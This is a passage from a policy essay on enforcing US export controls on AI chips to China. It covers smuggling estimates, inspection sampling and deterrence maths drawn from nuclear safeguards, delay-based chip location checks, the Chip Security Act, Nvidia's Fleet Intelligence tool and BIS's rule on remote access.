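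A ban that makes chips scarce should also make them expensive, so prices could in principle show how well the ban is working without a count of chips. Grunewald and Fist found in news reports from 2024 that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. That suggests the ban was a fairly small obstacle at the time for buyers with good contacts. Prices in China have risen a great deal since then, but partly because of Beijing's own limits on imports.

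The US government may know more than outsiders do. ChinaTalk hopes so, but Grunewald and Fist doubt it. BIS had $55 million for enforcement in 2024 and one officer to cover all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit what it can investigate in China. Exporters could track their chips more easily, but US law mainly punishes willful violations, so they have little reason to find out more than they must.

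Suppose BIS had worked much harder and halved smuggling, so that 330,000 H100e had reached China by the end of 2025 instead of 660,000. Both numbers are within Epoch AI's range, so nobody could have told from the public evidence that the effort had succeeded. If it had led to more prosecutions, the estimates might even have gone up.

This uncertainty makes it hard for officials to set priorities. If smugglers brought in only 290,000 H100e, they supplied far less than Chinese chipmakers (about 900,000, by ChinaTalk's estimate) or foreign data centers that rent to Chinese companies (about a million). Officials could then gain more by restricting remote access than by chasing smugglers. If the figure is 1.6 million, smuggling is China's largest source of compute, and officials should put stopping it ahead of restricting remote access.

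## How detection and deterrence change when only part is seen

Officials don't know how many chips smugglers have taken to China, but they can find out whether a particular company still has the chips it bought. They can do this by inspecting only some of the chips, provided they have a complete list of those the company should have.

### Checking a sample from a complete list

Suppose a company in Malaysia has declared 10,000 chips and secretly sent 1,000 of them to China. An inspector picks a serial number from the list at random and asks to see that chip. There is a 90% chance that the chip is there. If the inspector does this 30 times, the chance that all 30 chips are there is about 0.9³⁰, or 4%, so 30 checks have a 96% chance of turning up at least one missing chip. In general, if a share *s* of the chips is missing and the inspector checks *n* of them:

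chance of noticing ≈ 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

| Chips checked | 10% missing | 1% missing | 0.1% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 3% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

A few checks are therefore enough to find a large breach, but small breaches take many more. A company could try to exploit this by sending away only 1% of its chips each month. After the first month, it would have a 74% chance of passing 30 checks. But the missing chips would add up to 10% after ten months, when 30 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing the company. Inspectors can therefore detect gradual diversion, but it may take them months.

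For a given missing share, the size of the stock hardly affects how many checks inspectors need. They need about 300 to find a 1% loss with 95% probability, whether the company has 10,000 chips or a million. But a government may worry about the number of missing chips instead of the share. If losing 100 chips would be serious, inspectors need about 300 checks to find that loss among 10,000 chips and about 30,000 among a million.

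Nuclear inspectors work with fixed quantities of this kind. The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. As Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain, the agency judges a sample by the chance of finding at least one defective item when enough material for a bomb is missing. Its formula for the number of items to check is:

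*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*))

Here *N* is the number of items, *D* is the smallest number someone would have to tamper with to get enough material, and β is the agency's accepted probability of missing the loss. The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on how thorough it wants a check to be.

All these figures assume that inspectors recognize a problem whenever they check an affected chip. If a company replaces its missing chips with fakes that fool inspectors half the time, 30 checks have only a 79% chance of exposing a 10% loss, down from 96%. This is a realistic concern, because prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants tried to deceive inspectors.

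### Chips that are on no list

Sampling chips from a list gives no information about chips missing from it. Suppose that 30% of the companies with AI chips are not on the list, and that 100 companies have each sent a tenth of their chips to China. If listed and unlisted companies were equally likely to do this, about 70 of the 100 would be on the list. Checking 30 randomly chosen chips at each of those 70 would expose about 67 of them, or 96%.

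If the smugglers know which companies are on the list, however, they can work only through others. The inspectors will then find none of the 100, no matter how many chips they check. Every company they visit will have all its chips, so their results will look excellent, but they can't tell from those results whether smuggling has stopped or has moved somewhere they don't look.

Catching violators differs from ordinary quality control mainly because violators act strategically, which is why *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes the two. A factory can estimate its share of faulty parts from the ones it tests, since being faulty doesn't make a part less likely to be tested. Smugglers try to avoid inspection, and they may know a great deal about where the inspectors go.

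Extending the list from 70% of companies to 90% would raise the number caught from 67 to 86 if smugglers ignored the list. If they avoided it, the number would stay at zero as long as the unlisted 10% of companies had room for them. The gap then matters only if it is big enough for what somebody wants to do. In a country with a million H100s, a list that covers 90% of them leaves out 100,000, more than enough for a developer to hide a cluster of 20,000. A list that covers 99% leaves out only 10,000, so the developer would have to take at least half of the chips from companies that inspectors visit.

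Real smugglers probably fall between these extremes. They may not know exactly who is on a list, and a small unlisted company that suddenly orders thousands of chips attracts attention. Officials can also learn about unlisted chips from employees or customs records. But inspectors can't use any of this to calculate a detection rate, because it depends on luck and informants instead of a sample they control.

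A government could shrink the gap by putting every new chip on the list when it is sold. It would then have to monitor removals from the list, because a company could report working chips as scrap. People can steal nuclear material in a similar way, by overstating how much a plant has shipped or thrown away.

### What carries over from nuclear inspections

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how an advisory group quantified the agency's task in 1977. The group had to decide how large a loss inspectors should be able to detect, how soon and with what probability, and what rate of false alarms they could tolerate.

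The IAEA's "significant quantity" is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The time inspectors have to notice missing material depends on how quickly somebody could turn it into bomb components. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium, so inspectors have much less time with plutonium.

Regulators could set similar goals for chips. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the quantity to worry about would be about 14 million hours of H100 time at the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, or 28 million hours on 16-bit numbers. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could provide that in about one month at the 8-bit speed or two months at the 16-bit speed, so inspectors who came twice a year would often be too late. But unlike the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, which physics roughly determines, the amount of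 computing that makes a model dangerous is unknown, and it falls as developers find more efficient ways to train.

Chips are easier to count than uranium, which is often a powder or liquid that inspectors have to measure with some error. Each chip also has its own serial number. A country can hide missing uranium during an inspection by borrowing some from another plant, but a chip borrowed to replace a missing one would have the wrong number. The company being inspected would have to bring back the original chip or forge its identity.

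In other respects chips are much harder to control. A country that diverts spent reactor fuel still has to separate the plutonium and turn it into metal, and each step gives inspectors another chance to detect the diversion. A diverted chip works as soon as somebody plugs it in. Nuclear inspectors can also take environmental samples, while a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as any other unless it has kept a record.

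Nuclear inspectors work under agreements that require the inspected country to declare its nuclear material and let them in. China has signed no such agreement about chips, so American officials have to do most of their checking before the chips get there.

### Shavit's plan to sample chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (named after a language model), proposes sampling chips to find out what their owners have trained. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip would save a fingerprint of the model it held in memory. Inspectors would choose chips from an international directory of owners, confirm the serial numbers, read the saved fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. The owner would have to produce training records that accounted for each fingerprint. One incriminating chip would be enough to expose a training run that used thousands of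 chips.

The number of inspections looks manageable for large runs. Suppose there are ten million chips in the world, each three times as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers. A run of 10²⁵ operations would then use about 1,270 of them for a month. Each of those has a 95% chance of saving at least one fingerprint during the month, so about one chip in 8,300 worldwide would hold evidence. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one that does, inspectors must check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. Shavit assumes that an inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, which implies a staff of about 232. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

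Ten million such chips equal 30 million H100s. Epoch AI recently estimated the stock of leading designers' chips at 20 million H100 equivalents, so the stock has not yet outgrown the calculation's assumption. But fingerprints from early in a run could also have come from a legal run that stopped before reaching the limit. The calculation therefore applies only to runs of at least twice the legal limit.

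Inspectors would need many more checks if governments lowered the limit. Shavit calculates that, with ten million ordinary H100s in the world, they would need about 6,000 checks a year for a limit of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, 77,000 for 10²⁵, and 2.4 million for 3 × 10²³, the size of the run that produced GPT-3 in 2020. Several companies could also pool a few chips each, so inspectors would have to treat the world's chips as one stock instead of checking companies only when they seem suspicious.

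The plan depends on the directory. Shavit thinks governments could count new chips at the factories and record each change of owner, with the last known holder responsible for any that disappear. But companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, and governments may be unable to find some of them or add the recording feature. Anyone who can gather enough of these chips can do a training run that the system will never sample. He also leaves open how to prove that training records are genuine, so inspectors might pick the right chip and still accept a false explanation of what it did.

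### When smuggling pays

An inspection system can work without catching many people if the risk puts most of them off. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people commit crimes when the expected gain exceeds the expected punishment. Suppose a smuggler buys $10 million worth of chips and can resell them in China for $15 million. If the authorities catch the shipment, the smuggler loses the chips. With a chance *p* of getting caught, the expected profit in millions of dollars is:

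5 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p*

The smuggler's expected profit is positive until *p*, the chance of detection, reaches one third. If a court also imposes a $20 million fine, the smuggler risks losing $30 million to gain $5 million, and smuggling stops being profitable when *p* reaches 5/35, or about 14%. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for a country tempted to break an arms control treaty. The country will comply if the chance of detection exceeds *d* / (*b* + *d*), where *d* is what it gains from an undetected breach and *b* is what it loses from a detected one.

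The fine looks like an easy substitute for detection, since it costs little to write a larger number into a law. But the calculation changes if the authorities catch the smuggler only after the sale, when the chips are in China and the money is in the bank. It also depends heavily on the resale price:

| What happens to a smuggler who gets caught | Smuggling stops paying at (resale for $15 million) | Smuggling stops paying at (resale for $20 million) |
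|---|---|---|
| Loses the chips | 33% | 50% |
| Loses the chips and pays $20 million | 14% | 25% |
| Keeps the proceeds but pays $20 million | 25% | 50% |
| Keeps the proceeds and lives out of reach | never | never |

Smuggling is often detected late. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors announced charges about ten months after the alleged shipments. Epoch AI's median detection rate of about 25% for smuggling doesn't belong in the first row of the table because it includes cases that were detected long after the chips had gone.

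Delay matters differently to people who want to use the chips themselves. In one of Avenhaus's models, the violator's gain grows with every day before detection. If a diverted cluster is worth $2 million a month to its owner and getting caught would cost $12 million, diversion pays whenever it is likely to go unnoticed for more than six months. Delay can be decisive for a forbidden training run, because the owner can keep a copy of the finished model even if inspectors later take every chip.

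The last row of the table applies to many people in this trade. A dealer in Shenzhen who sells smuggled chips breaks no Chinese law, and American courts can't easily collect a fine there. If courts could collect the $20 million from only one in four smugglers whose shipments were stopped, the fine would average $5 million, and the threshold for the first resale price would rise from 14% to 25%.

Most schemes, though, need help from somebody prosecutors can reach, such as an employee of an American server maker. The threat of prison may deter that person, or at least make them demand more money to cooperate. Suppliers can also cut off a foreign company without going to court, as US authorities say Nvidia did with Megaspeed. This may hurt a business that depends on buying more chips more than a fine would, but it doesn't punish a front company set up for a single shipment.

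Becker's reasoning must also use the risk that smugglers believe they face, because they don't know the true detection rate any better than Epoch AI does. A few well-publicized arrests might deter them more than many successful inspections that nobody hears about. A government that wants chips for its military may not care about the resale price.

### Inspectors and violators who react to each other

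A smuggler's risk depends on what inspectors do, and inspectors may change what they do in response to smuggling. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the mathematics of such contests, a field that grew out of arms control work in the 1960s.

Avenhaus uses the example of ticket inspectors in Munich. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, checking 5% of passengers makes paying and dodging equally expensive on average. If passengers thought only about money, slightly more checks would make everyone pay. But then the checks would bring in no fines, and the transport company would be tempted to save money by cutting them. Passengers would then start dodging again. In this model neither side sticks to one choice, and some passengers always travel without a ticket.

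The inspector can escape from this cycle by announcing a rate of inspection and sticking to it, even when the inspections find nothing. For chips, that might mean giving every foreign data center a fixed chance of a visit each month. Budget officials would have to keep paying for visits that seemed pointless, since a long run of clean results is what successful deterrence looks like. (As the unlisted companies showed, it is also what complete failure can look like.)

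The checks also have to be unpredictable. Munich's ticket inspectors collected only about half of what they cost, although in theory they should have broken even. Avenhaus suggests that one reason was that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognize the inspectors.

Surprise is harder when the number of inspections is small. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) considers an inspector with a limited number of visits over a longer period and an inspected party that can see each visit. Suppose there is one visit in twelve months, and the inspected party loses as much if caught as it would gain from an undetected breach. By his formula, the chance that the visit falls in a given month should be one in thirteen for each of the first eleven months and two in thirteen for the last. If the inspector commits to these probabilities, the inspected party obeys the law until the visit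 takes place. After a visit in March, though, it can break the law without risk of inspection for the rest of the year.

An agency could decide separately each month whether to visit a company, so that a company that had just been inspected would face the same risk as before. The agency would then have to set aside enough money for a year that happened to have many visits. It should also inspect more often where cheating is more profitable, such as where companies hold the newest chips, but not so predictably that companies elsewhere can cheat safely.

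### False alarms

A chip may be missing because it broke or because the company made a mistake in its records, not because someone smuggled it. If every honest company has lost track of one chip in a thousand, an inspector who checks 300 chips at each will find at least one missing at 26% of them, as the table at the start shows.

Inspectors could raise an alarm only when at least two chips are missing. The share of honest companies that trigger a false alarm would fall from 26% to 4%, but the chance of catching a company that had diverted 1% of its chips would also fall, from 95% to 80%. The IAEA faces the same tradeoff, and it generally sets the false alarm probability for its material accounts at a low level, such as 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate.

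False alarms also weaken deterrence directly. An honest company that repeatedly faces investigations and delayed shipments gains less from obeying the law, and Avenhaus includes this loss when working out whether people will comply.

Inspectors can reduce the burden by starting with a check that takes little effort. Avellar suggests measuring how long chips take to respond to servers in known places, then using video or an in-person visit to investigate anything odd. Someone still has to follow up, and Avellar expects BIS to remain short of resources even if it gets the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for fiscal year 2027.

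### Gradual decline and sudden failure

Enforcement weakens gradually when violators can't tell where the gaps are. If a list shrinks from 90% of companies to 80% and nobody outside the government knows which ones dropped off, the chance of finding a 10% loss with 30 checks falls from 86% to 77%. Smuggling is still not worth the risk at every threshold in the table.

Differences among smugglers also soften the effect. One might need a profit of $5 million to take the risk, and another $10 million, so when enforcement weakens slightly, only those who were barely deterred return. Prices also adjust. A smuggler who stands to lose only the chips must resell a $10 million shipment for at least $15 million to break even if the chance of seizure is one third, and for $20 million if it is one half. The price of smuggled chips therefore rises and falls with enforcement, and the change in the number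 sold depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. A government that wants to limit China's total computing power can tolerate this kind of gradual failure.

The decline is much steeper when one large buyer is responsible for most of the risk. A drop in the chance of detection from 35% to 32% could be enough to make that buyer go ahead. A known gap is worse, because the buyer can avoid inspection altogether once the gap is big enough for the whole project.

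Inspectors may also lose access all at once. In Iran, they have been unable to visit key nuclear facilities since June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked some of them, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Four Western governments complained in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), published by the UK government, that the nuclear agency had lost all visibility of Iran's highly enriched uranium for over a year. It also didn't know the precise location of one enrichment plant that Iran had declared. Iran was visibly refusing inspections, and the agency's board had found it in breach of its obligations, but neither fact revealed where the uranium was. Chips in a foreign data center could disappear from view just as quickly if the host government stopped cooperating.

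A shortage of investigators can produce a collapse without any such crisis. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 companies each year and raise an alarm at 80% of those that have diverted chips and 4% of the honest ones. There are enough investigators to follow up 50 alarms, which they choose at random:

| Companies diverting chips | Alarms | Chance that a diverting company gets caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 80% |
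| 100 | 116 | 34% |
| 200 | 192 | 21% |
| 400 | 344 | 12% |

Suppose also that the chips are gone by the time anyone investigates, so that the only punishment is the $20 million fine. Diverting chips for a $5 million profit is then profitable on average if the chance of getting caught is below 25%, and the chance falls that low once about 160 companies are doing it. Companies have a reason to stop while there are fewer offenders than that, because they lose money on average, but beyond that number each new offender makes the others safer and gives more companies a reason to join. Once 400 companies were diverting chips, the government would need about 108 investigations a year to make it unprofitable again, although 50 were more than enough when only 100 companies were doing it.

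## Tracking chips after they are sold

An inspector can confirm that a chip is still in Malaysia by going there and reading its serial number, but no agency could do that regularly for millions of chips. An easier check is to send the chip a message over the internet and time the reply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended this method for export controls. The method shows roughly where a chip is, but not who is using it or for what.

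### What a signal's delay can prove

A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km in total. The chip is therefore no more than 1,000 km from the server. Each millisecond of round trip allows another 100 km of distance:

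| Round trip to a server in Singapore | Greatest possible distance | Could the chip be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | No |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Yes, but it could also be in Malaysia |

A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. A chip in Kuala Lumpur on a bad connection could easily take 30 milliseconds to reply. Inspectors can use replies to several servers to narrow the location to the area where the circles around those servers overlap.

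An owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but not nearer. A smuggler could gain a little by using radio links, which carry signals about 50% faster than fiber, but a 10-millisecond reply would still rule out anywhere more than 1,500 km away. GPS offers no such guarantee. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, attackers can fake its signals, which often can't get through data center walls anyway.

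The check works less well near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in under 2 milliseconds to prove that it hadn't crossed the border. This matters because smugglers have used Vietnam as a route. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a working service, built for a blockchain, that locates computers to within 100 km over much of the area it covers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the best accuracy at about 20 miles. That isn't precise enough to tell neighbouring data centers apart, or even to reliably tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

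A fast reply proves only that something holding the chip's key is nearby. An owner who stole the key could use an ordinary computer in Malaysia to reply for a chip in Shenzhen.

A chip also can't respond to delay-based checks while it is in a crate. Avellar notes that these checks provide little information during shipping and warehousing, when smugglers usually divert chips. US authorities have tried to cover part of this gap by hiding tracking devices in shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But investigators need some reason to suspect a shipment before they put a tracker in it.

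A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, broken, in a warehouse, or in a data center that its owner keeps offline for security. But if 2,000 new chips all fail to respond within two months of delivery, inspectors have a good reason to visit the buyer.

### CSET's comparison of methods

In *Tracking AI Chips*, published by CSET in September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compare five classes of methods for locating chips: visits by inspectors, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, guesses based on which networks a chip connects to, and delay-based checks, which they call ping-based.

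In an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise said that, of the methods assessed, only visits and delay-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. Video, for example, is not secure because an owner can stage a walkthrough or, as Avellar warns, generate one with AI.

The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each of the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

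This is strong evidence about which method is cheaper, because the ranking held across many combinations of assumptions. It is weaker evidence about how well delay-based checks would work in practice, since no regulator has used them against smugglers on a large scale and simulations can't reveal attacks that their designers didn't think of. The two methods also do different jobs. An unanswered message doesn't show what happened to a chip, so the CSET team wants inspectors to follow up suspicious cases.

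Delay-based checks should gain a greater advantage over inspections as the number of chips grows, because their main expense is the network of servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the higher figure, the network would cost $12.50 a year per chip for a million chips and $1.25 for ten million. Inspectors, by contrast, have to make more visits as more companies buy chips.

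IAPS had earlier estimated a much lower cost for a software-only system, less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Even the smaller network of new servers would cost that much in five months. The estimates may differ partly because the system might not need new servers, since a demonstration with H100s used servers rented from Google. The CSET team calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". All of these estimates are small compared with the trade at stake. The highest, $12.5 million a year, is 0.5% of what the buyer in the Supermicro case spent on servers.

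Measuring a chip's location reveals a breach only if someone also knows where the chip should be. Suppose a distributor in Singapore sells a chip to a company in Kuala Lumpur, which lawfully resells it to one in Bangkok. If the chip then replied from Bangkok, it would look diverted to anyone whose records ended with the distributor in Singapore. The CSET team therefore recommends making one organization responsible for knowing every chip's intended location, however often it changes hands. This could be BIS, the chip designers or an independent body. IAPS also thinks the method would work better with a central chip registry.

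CSET's team expects location checks to give investigators leads and to make smuggling more expensive, but it thinks the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention in the debate. Feldgoise says nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill would have given companies 180 days to put a "chip security mechanism" on controlled chips before exporting them. It would also have required exporters to report credible evidence that somebody had diverted or tampered with their chips, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains.

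The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. According to Rehman, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose the mechanism, such as delay-based checks, on-site audits or inventories. The requirement would apply when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would apparently not cover a chip that stayed with its current foreign owner.

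The longer deadline could make a big difference. If sales continue to double every nine months, the world's stock of AI computing power will be about two and a half times as large after a year. Most of the added chips would then have entered use before the requirement took effect, although those in the United States would not have needed to meet it.

Lawmakers have been trying to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that they were moving three export-control measures into the defense bill. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026), in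 *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of December 4, the Chip Security Act was not yet law but was likely to become law, because the final text of the defense bill was due within days and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has opposed the bill. In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in asking Congress for a technical review first, and warned that the tracking requirements might cost too much and still fail. In March 2026 it called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

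The claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weak. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But the H100 demonstration also suggests that tracking is feasible, and Nvidia has since begun promoting a tracking tool of its own. It is fairer to object that tracking is untested. Engineers have shown that chips can respond and that the timing works, but not that the system would withstand wealthy owners with strong reasons to defeat it.

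The industry also fears losing foreign customers who see tracked chips as American spying devices. Supporters reply that the government would receive little of the data. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns for the bill, says companies would keep the location records and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

That arrangement protects customers' privacy, but the government's visibility would depend on companies that profit from selling chips. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The CSET team wants an independent body certified by BIS to run the servers, so that companies with a conflict of interest don't control the system.

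### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement

Three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also continue to check chips at customers' sites.

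Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Epoch AI's count. That count includes other companies' chips, so the share of Nvidia's own is somewhat higher. The new requirement should increase coverage, but Nvidia hasn't said when neoclouds must comply, which chips the requirement covers, or what happens to companies that refuse.

Fleet Intelligence depends on signed messages that Nvidia supports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to a report relayed by Voltgrid News. If so, the tool can't provide the same evidence for the older H100s and H200s that make up much of the existing stock. Researchers have shown, however, that an H100 can take part in a delay-based check.

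The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so a front company could avoid it by telling a distributor that it was buying servers for its own research. The Chip Security Act would be harder to avoid this way, because it covers the chip whatever business the buyer is in. It would also bind Nvidia's competitors, so a customer couldn't escape tracking by switching to another American brand.

### Whether tracking allows narrower rules

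Supporters of tracking argue that a government that can locate chips doesn't need to restrict whole regions. Feldgoise expects location checks to help BIS write "more targeted rules". The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes tying exports to security features in the chips, including some that detect when an owner has moved a chip to a restricted region.

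The licence requirement for Malaysia is a good test of this argument. Suppose again that five of 100 Malaysian buyers are fronts for Chinese companies, and BIS doesn't know which. Three plan to ship their chips to China, and two plan to keep theirs in Malaysia and rent them to Chinese customers. If monthly checks had to confirm that every chip was still in Malaysia, BIS would identify the three smugglers soon after their chips left, and could let the honest companies buy without a licence. But the checks wouldn't detect the two that rent out their chips, because those chips would still be in Malaysia.

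Monthly checks would still come too late to stop the first shipment from being diverted, but they would be more useful against a repeat buyer. The company in the Supermicro case bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers over two years, or roughly $100 million a month if it spread its orders evenly. An alarm after two months could have ended the purchases at around $200 million. A fake server that fooled a visiting inspector would also have failed the monthly check, because it couldn't have signed the reply.

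Reliable location data would weaken the case for restrictions that exist because of smuggling. BIS justified its licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries by the risk of diversion, and it could relax that requirement for buyers who agree to location tracking. The data wouldn't justify relaxing the ban on China itself, because knowing that an H100 is in Shanghai doesn't show whether a hospital or a weapons laboratory is using it.

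US policy has not yet narrowed as tracking has advanced. BIS extended its licence requirement to the five countries in the same month that Nvidia announced its tracking requirement. The rule exempts American companies based on where they are headquartered, regardless of whether anyone can locate their chips. Congress plans to pass the Chip Security Act together with the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren supports both, along with a third bill on chipmaking equipment. She sees tracking as a way to make a broad ban work, and better enforcement may well make such bans more attractive to lawmakers.

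Critics think location data would reveal too little. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether it was running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

The critics are right about rules that depend on who uses a chip, and those rules are becoming more important. Tang and Tran call remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't import chips, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have about twice as much computing power abroad as in smuggled chips. But rules about where a chip may be can work without the context critics ask for, because a chip licensed only for Singapore cannot lawfully be in Shenzhen.

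Tech Policy Press also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers in complicated facilities and interpreting their locations would take vast infrastructure. That is a reasonable objection to following every chip from rack to rack, but export controls need much less detail. Warren asks only for a way to "tell what country it goes to", and a few hundred servers might be enough for that in most places.

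### Why owners would agree to tracking

Chip owners can break tracking rules. They have to install the software, keep it running, let its messages through their firewalls and report any resale, and someone has to notice and respond when they don't. A buyer in Shenzhen who has paid double for a smuggled server will not do any of this voluntarily, and American officials cannot force him to.

Nvidia can demand that neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence because these companies want more chips. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new US rules were "vilifying an entire region" and burdening honest customers. But if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help those customers get approval for chips, he said, "by all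 means, we're going to do it".

In this case control comes before visibility, which reverses the usual order of the argument. Nvidia and the US government already controlled the supply of new chips, and they can use that control to find out where the chips go. The AI Diffusion Rule would have worked the same way, since companies would have had to report on their chips in return for permission to build large data centers abroad.

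Some visibility still has to come first, because a seller cannot set conditions for a buyer it doesn't know exists. Nvidia often deals only with the server maker at the start of a chain of resales, so it would have to require server makers and distributors to pass the conditions on, then check that they did. But knowing the name on an order is far easier than knowing where millions of chips are. A government can start with buyers' names, use its control of supply to demand more information, and use what it learns to decide who gets the next shipment.

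The more a buyer needs a seller, the more information the seller can extract. A neocloud that plans to expand every year has a lot to lose by refusing to share it. A front company set up for one large purchase has nothing to lose once the servers arrive, unless the seller holds a deposit or delivers in stages. Buyers who can get by with Huawei's chips also have less reason to accept Nvidia's conditions.

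The seller also has little control over chips it has already delivered. This matters less as sales grow. If sales keep doubling every nine months, then nine months after tracking begins, chips sold before it will account for half of all the computing power ever sold, and after 27 months they will account for an eighth. But the old chips will still work, and people who want to avoid tracking will have good reason to buy them second-hand.

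Foster wants to make tracking harder to refuse. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. Building that check into the chip would be a form of on-chip licensing, and the seller would no longer need the promise of future sales to make the owner cooperate.

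## Knowing who uses the chips and what they train

A Chinese company can use an H100 in Malaysia without moving the chip. An engineer in Shanghai can log in to a data center in Johor, upload data, start a training run and download the finished model. The chip would pass every location check because it would still be where it was supposed to be.

Until November 2026, such an arrangement often broke no US rule. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, explains that BIS decided in 2009 that offering computing power over a network fell outside its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy H100s, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian cloud company. This probably helps to explain why remote access is the largest source of compute in ChinaTalk's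 estimate for China. (BIS also made claims in its new rule about the legal status of earlier arrangements, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable.)

### The limit of 12 million TPP

Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement still applies if the chips are built into a foreign server.

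The limit equals about 760 H100s, or about 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At peak speed, 760 H100s would take about two and a half months to perform 10²⁵ operations and just over two years to perform 10²⁶. A customer just below the limit can do a good deal of AI research, but it can't train the largest models on those chips alone. BIS may allow a customer to exceed the limit, because it decides licence applications case by case.

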